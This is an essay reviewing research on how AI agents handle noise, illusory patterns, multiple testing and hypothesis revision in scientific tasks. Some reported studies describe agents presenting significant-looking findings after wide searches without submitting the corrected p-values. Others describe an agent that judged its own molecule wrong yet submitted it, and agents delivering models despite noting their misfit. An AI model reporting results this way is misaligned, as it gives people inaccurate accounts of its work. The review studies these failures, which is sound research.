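*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) gives an agent 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 imaginary proteins, each a string of four letters. Only 7 percent of the proteins work at all. A typical reading is off by about 7 percent. The agent can use each measurement on a new protein or on one it has already tested, so each repeat leaves one fewer for new proteins. The instructions don't mention measurement error. The agent doesn't have to state a rule, so the test covers only how it deals with noise.

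How often it should repeat a measurement depends on how close the best candidates are. Suppose two proteins have true values of 7.5 and 7.7. After one reading each, the worse one looks better 40 percent of the time, and four readings each reduce that only to about 30 percent. When the best candidates are far apart, one reading is usually enough. The researchers used two sets of values, both with a best possible value of 8.76. One is artificial and has top candidates that are close together. The other comes from measurements of a real protein called GB1 and has top candidates that are well separated.

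| | Released | Repeats, artificial | Final value | Repeats, GB1 | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | February 2026 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
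| Simple program | | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

Noise was not the main reason the first three models repeated measurements far too often, since they still spent between half and nearly all of their measurements on repeats when every reading was exact. Most of the new proteins they proposed didn't work, so they seem to have run out of new ones to try. On GB1, DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of 2.4 different proteins per run. The models repeated much less when Karim and Keon gave them a list of ten untried candidates, and on GB1 the final values of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 rose by more than three points.

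Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. On the artificial values, it based its final choice on a single reading in 78 percent of runs, so it often picked a protein whose one reading was good by chance. Replacing its last four measurements with repeat measurements of its leading candidates would have recovered only about a quarter of the loss.

GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest model, had the best balance on GB1, although its lead over the simple program could be due to chance. On the artificial values, it did no better than the older models. All five models ran without tools and with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so these scores may understate what they can do. But even with reasoning on, Opus 4.7 used 69 percent of its measurements on repeats.

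These percentages don't show whether the agents repeated the readings that most needed repeating. An agent that retests one protein 40 times has a high share of repeats even if it never checks a surprising result. The evidence on surprising results comes mostly from single cases. In *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), agents launch particles in simulated worlds with altered laws of motion and try to explain how the particles move. In a world with 26 particles, Claude Opus 4.7 still explained the physics well when the noise was half as large as the variation in the particles' paths. Its logs show that it recognized the noise and designed experiments to reduce its effect. In a world with only two particles, the explanations from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 got much worse once the noise passed 20 percent.

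*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which had experts review how agents handled open research problems, describes a less encouraging case with a newer model. Claude Fable 5.1 noticed that a result from a simulated fusion reactor might be an artifact of the simulation's numerical settings, but it didn't change the relevant setting to check. Repeating the same simulation would not have helped, because any such artifact would appear again.

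### When is a misfit only noise?

Agents can also make the first of the two errors, explaining noise when they should ignore it. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) adds errors to the user messages and tool outputs that an agent receives during ordinary tasks. In most of its settings, reasoning models coped worse than models that answer directly, and the paper reports that they often invented information to make the errors seem reasonable. However, the tasks don't involve finding a hidden rule.

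The second error is easier to detect if the learner knows how large the noise is. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) gave agents noisy recordings of simulated devices, such as a battery-driven motor, and told them the noise level. The agents had to build a working model of each device from standard parts. A model passed if its typical error was at most 1.41 times the noise, the point at which the model's own error is as large as the noise.

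Forty-eight of the models that followed the building rules failed, and 40 of them didn't fit even the recordings that the agents had used to build them. The median error in those 40 cases was 3.6 times the noise, a misfit that noise alone would almost never produce over a whole recording. The agents could have found the problem by dividing the error by the noise, and nearly all of them had reported both numbers. About half of the reports mentioned the misfit, so those agents delivered the model despite having seen it. But they did not know the passing mark, and more models passed when the researchers stated one. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from 2026, passed on all four simulated devices every time, even when the mark was not stated.

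A rule can fit the data to within the noise and still describe the wrong mechanism. In the motor task, a model with friction that grows with speed and one with constant friction both had errors within 1.03 times the noise, so both passed. Yet over about 14,000 readings, their total squared errors, measured in units of the noise, differed by about 300, or about 2 percent. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, this small difference means the readings are about e^150 times more likely under one model than under the other. An agent that stops as soon as its rule fits to within the noise would miss this evidence, which it could find by comparing the two models on the same readings.

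## Do models see rules where there are none?

The experiments so far always had a rule to find, so a wrong answer could come from poor tests, flawed evidence or a mistake in writing the rule down. Researchers can also run a null condition, in which there is no rule. Any rule a model reports is then false, and they don't have to judge how close it came to the truth.

A low rate of false findings doesn't by itself show good judgment, because an agent that always answers "no rule" never reports a false one. Suppose one agent reports a rule in 5 percent of the cases without one and 40 percent of the cases with one, while another does so in 40 and 80 percent. The second agent finds twice as many real rules, but it also accepts weaker evidence. If each agent relies on a score that is normally distributed, with the same spread in both kinds of case, loosening the first agent's standard until it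 also reported a rule in 40 percent of the cases without one would raise its detections to 87 percent, so the first agent is better at telling the cases apart.

A model might report a false rule because the request implies one exists, because the model misjudges what chance can produce, or because it tried many analyses and reported the one that looked best. Researchers can test whether the request is the cause by making "no pattern" an acceptable answer. To test the model's sense of chance, they can give it a finished analysis and ask only what it shows, so it has no analyses to choose from. To test for selection, they can run the agent's chosen analysis on fresh data, where a result due to chance should disappear.

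### A medicine that does nothing

Psychologists study false beliefs about causes with lists of cases. Suppose 200 patients have a disease and half of them take a pill:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take it | 40 | 60 |

The usual measure, ΔP, is the probability of the outcome with the cause minus its probability without the cause. Here it is 40/100 − 40/100 = 0. If 60 of the pill-takers had recovered, it would be 0.2. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* reports that people detect real relationships of this kind well but tend to give positive ratings even when ΔP is zero.

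In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three models from 2024 a thousand such lists, each with 20 to 100 patients and a ΔP of zero. The models rated the treatment's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Average rating | Ratings of zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

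Ratings were no lower for invented treatments than for real ones, such as paracetamol for fever, where a model could reasonably draw on what it already knew. The shorter lists are too small to rule out a real effect. If 4 of 10 patients recover in each group, the 95 percent interval for the true difference in recovery rates runs from about −43 to +43 percentage points. But the best estimate is still zero, which doesn't justify a rating of 75.

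A rating may not measure belief well, though. Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023), in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, showed people a light and a series of electric shocks that were unrelated to it. In one experiment, a shock came half the time whether the light was on or off. People who used a scale from 0 (no effect) to 100 (definitely causes shock) gave an average rating of 43. Those who used a scale from −100 (definitely prevents shock) to 100 gave an average of 17. Both groups estimated the frequency of shocks fairly accurately, so the scale accounted for much of the apparent illusion. On the one-sided scale, people can't answer that the light prevents shocks, and the correct answer, 0, is at one end, which people tend to avoid. Random answers would also average 50 on the one-sided scale and 0 on the other.

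Language models may avoid extreme numbers too, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge, and Claude's median rating was 50. Still, the instructions described 50 as "quite effective", and a tendency toward the middle of the scale can't explain GPT-4o mini's average of 75.7. A bigger gap is that the study never tested the models on a treatment that worked. GPT-4o mini might rate an effective drug at 98, which would mean it can distinguish good drugs from useless ones but uses the scale badly, or it might again give a rating of 76, which would mean its ratings don't depend on the evidence.

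The same models looked less biased when they didn't have to give a number. In an earlier paper with the same title, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) asked the models to write news headlines for research abstracts that reported meaningless correlations. The share of headlines that claimed or suggested a cause ranged from 17.5 percent for Claude to 35.4 percent for GPT-4o mini, compared with 22 percent of press releases in a study of human writers.

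### Patterns in random numbers

Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, showed five models the start of each of 724 number series and asked them to "explain the regularity". The title comes from Francis Bacon's name for the human habit of seeing more order in the world than there is. Of the series, 100 were random, such as 54, 1, 78, 7, 49. A model passed if it described a pattern that fit the five numbers or said that the series was random, and failed if it described a pattern that did not fit.

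The researchers then repeated the test with a prompt that allowed "random" as an answer. The table shows how often the models gave a false pattern for a random series. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024 and the others from 2025.

| Model | Original prompt | "Random" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 48% | 6% |
| o4-mini | 57% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 14% |

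Pressure to answer therefore explains most of the errors in four of the five models. With the new prompt, they still identified every series that rose by a constant amount, so they weren't just calling everything random. But they missed some rules that noise slightly obscured. When the steps in a series grew steadily but one number was off by one, o4-mini called the series random 59 percent of the time. The scoring counted this as correct, although a rule had produced the other four numbers.

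The test is weaker evidence of whether models have a poor sense of chance, because a model could pass by treating a coincidence as the rule behind the series. The series 54, 1, 78, 7, 49 does alternate between falling and rising, but so do about 27 percent of random five-number series. Models failed by giving descriptions that didn't fit the numbers, which is a form of premature commitment, since checking the five numbers would have exposed the mistake.

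The model o3 also graded all the answers, and it accepted only 52 of its own 100 answers about random series. In 28 of those 52, it had answered that the series was random. Some of its explanations involved tarot, atomic numbers or telephone country codes. Ishikawa and colleagues conclude that o3 stated patterns it recognized as wrong. But the grading was a separate task, and the grading prompt included a description of how each series had been generated. o3 could recognize its errors when it was asked to check and told that the series was random, but it may not have recognized them when it answered.

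### Groups, companies and coincidences

In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared nine models with people on three tasks, with 100 people per task. In one, participants read 39 statements about two animal communities and chose a teammate from one of them. The larger community had 26 statements, 18 of them favorable, and the smaller had 13, 9 of them favorable, so the favorable share was 69 percent for both. A second task used the same design with two companies and an investment choice.

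In the third task, participants rated how strongly two events, such as a surge of emails and a promotion decision, were connected. The scale ran from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain".

| | Chose smaller community | Chose smaller company | Rating of connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 5% | 21% | 5.89 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
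| Average of nine models | 15% | 31% | 5.37 |

Mai and colleagues conclude that the models see illusory patterns more strongly than people do. Asking the models to reason step by step narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The choices between groups are weaker evidence than they look, because a larger sample is a legitimate reason to prefer a group. Suppose a learner starts out believing that every favorable rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After reading the statements, it should expect the next one about the larger community to be favorable with probability (18 + 1) / (26 + 2), or 67.9 percent, compared with (9 + 1) / (13 + 2), or 66.7 percent, for the smaller community. The learner would be right to choose the larger community every time, and a forced choice would not show how slight its preference was.

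The researchers therefore tried a version in which the larger community had the lower favorable rate, with 16 of 24 statements favorable against 9 of 13. The same calculation gives 65.4 percent for the larger community and 66.7 percent for the smaller. Four models still chose the smaller community only 22 to 35 percent of the time. This is better evidence that they gave too much weight to size, but the two rates are so close that a learner who started with a firmer expectation that about half of all statements are favorable would still prefer the larger community.

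The task about connected events isn't a true null condition, because the events might be connected, so the controls are more useful here. GPT-5.2 gave an average rating of 2.55 when the order of events argued against a connection, 6.24 in the original ambiguous version, and 6.98 when records showed that the connection was real. Its ratings rose with the strength of the evidence, but it rated a suggestive coincidence almost as highly as a documented link. Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024, was more cautious about the ambiguous version, with ratings of 2.67, 4.58 and 6.70 in the same three conditions.

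#### Changing the model from inside

The researchers also tried to reduce the effect by changing the internal activity of three small open models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity into features that people can often interpret. First they added a reminder to the prompt to avoid unsupported links, and recorded which features became more or less active. Then they removed the reminder and, while the model wrote its answer, pushed the ten features that had changed most in the same direction the reminder had.

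The models then chose the smaller community 18 to 29 percentage points more often, and their ratings of the ambiguous connections fell by 8 to 25 percent. For Llama 8B, the average rating fell from 5.94 to 4.48. The quality of the models' answers dropped by about 5 percent. The adjustment may also have made the models less willing to accept real connections, but these results cover only the original tasks. Repeating the adjustment on the version with documented links would test this.

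### Forecasting returns without a signal

An agent that analyzes data can make many more false discoveries than a model that answers one question. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that such agents can produce claims faster than scientists can verify them.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) measured both false positives and detections. Each agent received 700 months of simulated stock returns and eight series that might predict them. It could fit and test models, and then had to report whether its best forecast would beat the historical average in later months. In 110 samples, nothing predicted returns. In another 80, one series weakly predicted returns, explaining 1 percent of the variation. For comparison, Liu ran a standard regression test on the same data, with a correction for testing several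 predictors.

| | False positives | Detections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% |
| Regression test | 8% | 56% |

Terra seems to be the best detector, but its high detection rate came mostly from accepting weak evidence. It also reported success in 44 percent of the samples with nothing to find. Liu therefore loosened the regression test until it had as many false positives as each agent. Compared with the loosened test, Terra and the other two agents that used commercial models from 2026 detected between 10 percentage points fewer and 11 points more of the real predictors, depending on how Liu matched the false positives. None of these differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. The agent that used Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, detected 26 to 42 points fewer than the test.

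The instructions didn't set a standard of evidence, so the agents weren't breaking a rule, but they were overconfident. When a commercial agent predicted that its forecast would beat the average, its mean stated probability was 59 to 69 percent, but the forecast succeeded only 35 to 48 percent of the time.

Liu then told the agents, in one added sentence, to report success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5 percent level after accounting for every specification they had tried. Liu also reran Sol and Terra without the sentence, in case the models had changed since the first experiment.

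| | False positives, without → with the sentence | Detections, without → with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% → 3% | 74% → 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% → 0% | 59% → 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% → 1% | 71% → 15% |

An agent that applies a stricter standard will normally miss more real predictors. A regression test as strict as Opus had become would detect about 39 percent of the weak predictors, so Opus missed no more than its stricter standard required. But a test with a false-positive rate of 1 percent would still detect about 25 percent of them, far more than Sol did and probably more than Terra did. The sentence made Sol and Terra cautious but did not make them good at weighing the evidence.

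The sentence both set a threshold and told the agents to allow for their search, so it is hard to tell which cause of false findings it removed. The agents were sensitive to wording. In a related experiment that mixed samples with and without a signal, Opus reported success 32 percent of the time after reading that forecasting was very unlikely to work, and 61 percent after reading that earlier research had found a genuine signal. A careful analyst would also consider earlier research, but should give it less weight as the data accumulate.

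### Searching until something looks significant

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is at most 0.05, so when there is no real effect, a sound test gives a false positive about one time in twenty. The risk is higher if an agent runs many tests and reports the best result. With 18 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60 percent, and with 80 tests it is 98 percent. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that agents now compute p-values routinely, but that nobody has automated the judgment of whether a test is appropriate, has enough data and accounts for the other tests.

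In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents data from simulated trials of a job-support program. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, measured at two times. The program affected none of the outcomes. The prompt asked for a "compelling, defensible finding" and encouraged the agents to explore.

| | Reported a significant finding | Opening gave no concrete reason for doubt | Opening said that the finding fails |
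|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88% | 70% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 31% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 35% | 54% |

The last two columns are shares of the reports with a significant finding. They don't add up to 100 percent because a report could also open with a milder warning.

The researchers checked whether Luna's false findings came from invalid statistics or from selecting among analyses. They took the analysis code Luna had chosen in a companion experiment, where the program did raise employment, and ran it on thousands of new datasets with no effect. The code gave significant results only 4.1 to 5.9 percent of the time, as valid tests should. Luna could therefore write a valid test, and its false findings came from choosing the analysis after seeing the results. The other agents' own reports also suggest a wide search, with medians of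 312 to 378 tests.

A poor sense of chance can't be the whole explanation either. Sol, Sonnet and Opus nearly always included a correction for multiple tests somewhere in their reports, but they never submitted the corrected p-value with the finding. This is clearer evidence than o3's grading that a model may present a pattern it has reason to reject. However, the prompt asked for a finding, and none of these runs tested a version that said "nothing" was an acceptable answer.

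The agents' own corrections are also unreliable, because each agent counts only the tests it happened to run. In 200 runs on real data with the treatment labels shuffled, Sol's count varied from 12 to 1,252. Gunsilius and colleagues propose replaying the agent instead. They reset it, give it many random subsets of the data, and record how often it picks the same analysis again. They then compare that rate between subsets where the analysis looks at least as significant as it did originally and subsets where it doesn't.

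In one case, Luna studied whether a rise in the minimum wage had changed employment at fast-food restaurants, and reported a p-value of 0.0252. It picked the same analysis in 12.6 percent of the favorable subsets and 7.2 percent of the others. The corrected p-value is

0.0252 × 0.126 / (0.0252 × 0.126 + 0.9748 × 0.072) ≈ 0.043.

If Luna had picked the analysis equally often in both kinds of subset, the p-value would have stayed the same. On the simulated trials with no effect, this correction cut Luna's false positive rate from 98 to 5.1 percent. The correction also misses some real effects. When the program raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test planned in advance found the effect 79 percent of the time, while Luna's corrected analysis found a significant effect 49 percent of the time.

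Agents don't select for striking results in every task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported false findings in 74 percent of the simulated trials, but on the minimum-wage data it picked the same analysis about 90 percent of the time in both kinds of subset. It also usually wrote that it would not lead with the most striking result.

#### Shuffling real data

Researchers can also create a null condition from real data. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, took 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and shuffled every column separately. This keeps the values in each column but destroys any relationship between columns. An agent built on GPT-5.2-Codex, a model from late 2025, analyzed each dataset 100 times unshuffled and 100 times shuffled, and answered the question on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

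Comparing the agent's answers for the original data with those for shuffled data avoids the main problem with the medicine ratings, since an agent that rates everything at 50 will give the same answers to both. For five datasets, the agent's answers leaned toward yes and differed clearly from its answers for shuffled data. For a dataset on schools, the average answer was 55.8, slightly toward yes, but the answers overlapped too much with those for shuffled data to be trusted. The answers for the other five datasets leaned toward no. A single run could produce a yes for any of the 11.

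The agent sometimes reported a strong relationship even when the data had been shuffled. Rewolinski and colleagues read those analyses and found that the agent had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. They give examples of both errors but no counts. Asking the agent how sure it was did not help much. A supervising copy estimated how many of 100 repeat analyses would give a more positive answer, and on shuffled data its estimates had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true figures.

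A single experiment could measure all three causes by giving the same shuffled data to several copies of a model. Some copies would see one finished test, while others could search the data freely. Half of each group would be asked for a finding, and half would be told that "no effect" is an equally good answer. If copies that saw one test and were told this still reported false findings, that would point to a poor sense of chance. The increase in false findings among copies asked for a finding would measure pressure, and the increase among copies that searched would measure selection. Repeating the comparison on data with a known effect would show how many real discoveries each remedy prevents.

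## Do agents revise a hypothesis when the evidence goes against it?

An agent that settles on a false rule can still recover if it treats the rule as provisional. To do that, it has to run tests that could refute the rule, use the results, and change its confidence in proportion to the evidence. Suppose it has concluded that object A lights the machine by itself. It might never put A on alone, so that no result could prove it wrong. It might put A on alone, see the machine stay dark, and remain as confident as before. Or it might overreact. If it knows that one reading in five is wrong, it shouldn't drop a rule that twenty readings support because of a single dark one.

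### Wason's number game

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. They could propose other sets of three numbers and learn whether each set followed it. People tended to guess something like "even numbers that go up by two" and then test sets that fit the guess, such as 8, 10, 12. The rule was any three increasing numbers, so all of these sets got a yes. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have refuted the guess. Only six people were right the first time they announced a rule, though 21 found it eventually. Psychologists use the term confirmation bias for the habit of looking for support for what one already believes.

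*Failing to Falsify* tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 on a version of the game, three of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of eleven setups. Each setup played 80 games with 16 different rules. In each of 45 rounds, the model stated its current guess and then proposed three numbers to test. It succeeded if any of its guesses was right.

The researchers divided the number of tests that contradicted the model's current guess by the number that fit it. In Wason's study, people whose first answer was right averaged 1.79, and the others averaged 0.24. The models' ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so all of them mostly ran tests that fit their guesses. Setups with higher ratios tended to succeed more often. Success rates ranged from 6 percent to 73 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest. GPT-4o found the rule in nine games, each time with its first guess, before it had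 tested anything.

The correlation doesn't show that contradictory tests caused the success, and the three models that played both ways give a reason for doubt:

| | Success, no reasoning | Success, reasoning | Ratio, no reasoning | Ratio, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

With reasoning, all three models found more rules even though they ran a smaller share of tests against their own guesses. The improvement must have come from something else, perhaps from thinking of better hypotheses or learning more from each answer.

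The researchers also tried two techniques that psychologists had developed for people. In one, they told the model to pick a feature of the last example and test a set with the opposite feature. In the other, they asked it for two rules, one for the sets that get a yes ("DAX") and one for the sets that don't ("MED"). A model that looks for support for its MED rule will propose sets outside its DAX rule, so its habit of seeking confirmation also tests the DAX rule.

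| Average success | Ordinary prompt | Opposites | Two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six setups with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five setups without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The researchers report that the techniques raised average success from 42 to 56 percent, which matches the six setups with reasoning. Without reasoning, the two-rule technique made results worse. The opposites prompt changes which tests the model runs and also gives it a way to interpret the results: if a set with the opposite feature still gets a yes, that feature is probably irrelevant. This guidance may be why QwQ-32B's success rose from 50 to 59 percent with that prompt while its ratio hardly changed.

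### When can a fitting test refute a guess?

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that a test that fits a guess can also refute it. One of the games in *Failing to Falsify* starts with the numbers 97, 67, 37. Suppose the model guesses "all positive" and the true rule is "all prime". If the model tests 4, 6, 8, which fits its guess, the answer is no and the guess is refuted. If it tests −4, 6, 8, which doesn't fit, the answer is also no, but the model expected that, so it doesn't learn that its guess is wrong.

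Suppose the model guesses "all prime" and the true rule is "at least one prime". Every set that fits the guess gets a yes. Only a set that doesn't fit the guess, such as 97, 4, 6, can refute it.

A test that fits the model's guess can show that the guess is too broad, but not that it is too narrow. Since the model doesn't know which mistake it has made, it also needs tests that don't fit the guess. The researchers used the ratio because most of their rules were broad. Some were narrow, such as "all cube numbers", and for those a low ratio isn't necessarily a fault.

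*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) used a word game to track how each guess related to the true rule. The player sees three items, such as a bat, a bird and a primate, and has to find the category the hidden rule allows, such as "animal". The opening items always come from a narrower category, such as "vertebrate", so early guesses are usually too narrow. Twelve models played 100 games each, with up to 20 turns per game. GPT-5.2-Chat, from late 2025, scored highest at 75 percent, while DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model without reasoning, scored 41 percent.

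Only 27 percent of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests fit its current guess, compared with 66 to 82 percent for the models without reasoning. It therefore tested against its own guess much more often than any model in the number game, though the two games are too different to compare directly. Models that ran more tests that fit their guess won fewer games (a rank correlation of −0.78). The design makes this result likely, because in most turns the guess was too narrow and a test that fit it could not refute it.

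The researchers also measured how often a test's answer refuted the current guess. The rate ranged from 18 percent for Llama 4 Maverick to 59 percent for GPT-OSS-20B. Even testing items that don't fit the guess often fails to refute it. For example, if the guess is "vertebrate" and the player tries three kinds of chair, the answer is no, as the guess predicts; an insect would have been a better test.

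When models lost, they had often drifted to guesses that only partly overlapped with the rule, or to spelling rules such as "all items start with the letter a", instead of broadening "vertebrate" to "animal". GPT-5.2-Chat guessed at least one spelling rule in 92 percent of the games it lost. Lost games usually last longer, though, so they leave more turns for odd guesses, and a model may try spelling only after its better ideas have failed.

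### Do scientific agents use contrary results?

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly required following a procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. In others, the agent had to find something hidden, such as the metal ions in a solution, the structure of a molecule, or the layout of a circuit. The models were GPT-4o, from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, both from 2025.

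The researchers turned each of a sample of traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent wrote, did and saw, into a graph to study how the agents reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each trace in overlapping stretches of 20 messages and labeled every hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment and commitment. In a second pass it drew arrows between them, for example from a hypothesis to its test, from the test to its result, and from the result to any hypothesis it supported or contradicted. Software then searched the graphs for patterns. It counted a result as unused if no arrow led from it to a later judgment or hypothesis, and counted a revision only if an arrow led from an old hypothesis to a new one.

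By this count, agents left evidence unused in 68 percent of the traces and revised a hypothesis in response to contrary evidence in 26 percent. In 71 percent, they never revised a hypothesis.

In one example, Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule and obtained a list of 20 candidates that included the right answer, but then guessed other structures one at a time without going back to the list. In another, it compared a simulated spectrum of its proposed molecule with the measured one. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measurement had three. The agent wrote that its proposal must be wrong, then blamed the mismatch on errors in the simulation and submitted the same molecule. This is worse than GPT-5 mini's premature commitment in CausaLab, because GPT-5 mini may not have noticed that its equations conflicted with its data.

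The percentages are harder to interpret than the examples:

| Share of traces in which the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| left evidence unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| never revised a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |

Sonnet 4.5 performed best on the tasks but left evidence unused in the largest share of traces. One likely reason is that it also made the most tool calls, since a trace can count even if the agent ignored only one of 30 results. Under the labeling instructions, every tool output also counted as evidence, even a list of files. This may be why unused evidence was more common in procedural tasks (82 percent of traces) than in tasks with something to discover (60 percent).

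The 26 percent for revision has the wrong denominator for judging stubbornness. It includes agents whose first hypothesis was right and agents that never met any contrary evidence. A better comparison is between revisions and unresolved contradictions, and here Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis in more traces than it left a contradiction standing. (The table's figures also conflict with the text of the paper's appendix, which gives revision rates of 4 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 1 percent for GPT-4o.)

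The labeling also misses revisions that an agent doesn't put into words. The labeling model had instructions to mark only what the text stated explicitly and to leave out anything doubtful, so an agent that switches ideas without saying so counts as never having revised. In one published example, an agent moved from a theory about a file location to one about the heating rate after its simulation failed several times, but the graph shows six hypotheses and no revisions.

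To check the labels, three experts reviewed 25 traces and agreed with the labeling model on 95.7 percent of items. But they seem to have judged only existing labels, which would catch false arrows better than missing ones. This matters because the study identifies unused evidence and absent revisions by missing arrows. The study is good evidence that these models sometimes ignored results that mattered, but it gives only a weak indication of how often they did so.

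Another experiment in the same study avoids the labeling. The researchers replayed part of an earlier attempt at a task and let the agent continue from there. Agents normally solved the selected ion and molecule identification tasks 20 to 80 percent of the time, but they succeeded at most 12 percent of the time when they inherited nearly all of a failed attempt. The inherited reasoning probably misled them, but the replay also repeated the earlier actions, which in the ion task could have used up some of the limited sample.

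#### Does the harness matter?

Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated how much different factors affect success. The language model's reasoning ability, measured with separate sets of questions about each domain, accounted for 41.4 percent of the variation that their statistical model explained. The domain and breadth of the task accounted for 30.1 percent, and the harness for 1.5 percent. They conclude that better harnesses alone can't fix the agents' reasoning.

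The harness figure supports a much narrower conclusion. The study compared only two simple harnesses, which differ mainly in how the model writes tool calls. Neither makes the agent plan, list rival hypotheses or summarize what it has learned, and both cut old messages to 100 characters when the record gets too long. In ARC-AGI-3, two changes to how a harness handled memory nearly tripled one model's score. The share also depends on which models and harnesses a study includes, and comparing three models of very different ability across two similar harnesses will make the model look important and the harness unimportant.

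### How much should one result count?

An agent that uses a contrary result still has to decide how much to revise its hypothesis. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90 percent of the time, and the other three show red or green equally often. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some blocked each round, and then says which button is the mostly red one.

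Each button starts with a 25 percent chance of being the odd one. A red result multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and a green result multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Three reds in a row from button A raise its probability to 66 percent, but a single green then cuts it to 28 percent. A player who just counts colors would still strongly favor A.

The best possible player wins 67.8 percent of these games. The 50 human participants won about 61 percent, as did the best model, GPT-5 mini from 2025. To find out why players fell short, the researchers calculated how often each would have won by always naming the most probable button given its own presses. Any gap between that figure and 67.8 percent comes from pressing the wrong buttons, and the rest of the player's shortfall comes from drawing the wrong conclusion from the results.

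Extended reasoning cut the losses from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but those from poor presses by only 3.0. Several models with extended reasoning drew conclusions at least as well as people. Every model chose its presses worse than people, although for one the difference could be due to chance. In the number game, reasoning also raised success without making the models test against their guesses. In both studies, reasoning seems to help models use evidence more than it helps them look for it.

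#### The same estimate with different evidence behind it

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used coin tosses to measure how firmly a learner holds a belief, which the final choice in the button game doesn't show. Suppose one learner has seen 6 heads in 8 tosses and another has seen 48 in 64. If both started by treating every bias of the coin as equally likely, they now estimate the chance of heads at 70 and 74 percent. After both see 16 more tosses with only 4 heads, the first learner's estimate should drop to 42 percent and the second's only to 65, because the second rests on much more evidence.

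The researchers gave nine open models information about a coin, added new tosses, and used the change in each model's predictions to estimate how many tosses' weight it gave the earlier information. For 64 earlier tosses, the correct weight is 64. When the models saw those tosses written out one by one, the weight ranged from 20 to 53, depending on the model. When they saw only the totals, it ranged from 9 to 151. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion.

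The wording of the question also mattered. After a source told a model the coin's bias, no number of new tosses would change the model's answer to one question, but in its answer to an equivalent question, the source's claim carried only as much weight as 54 tosses.

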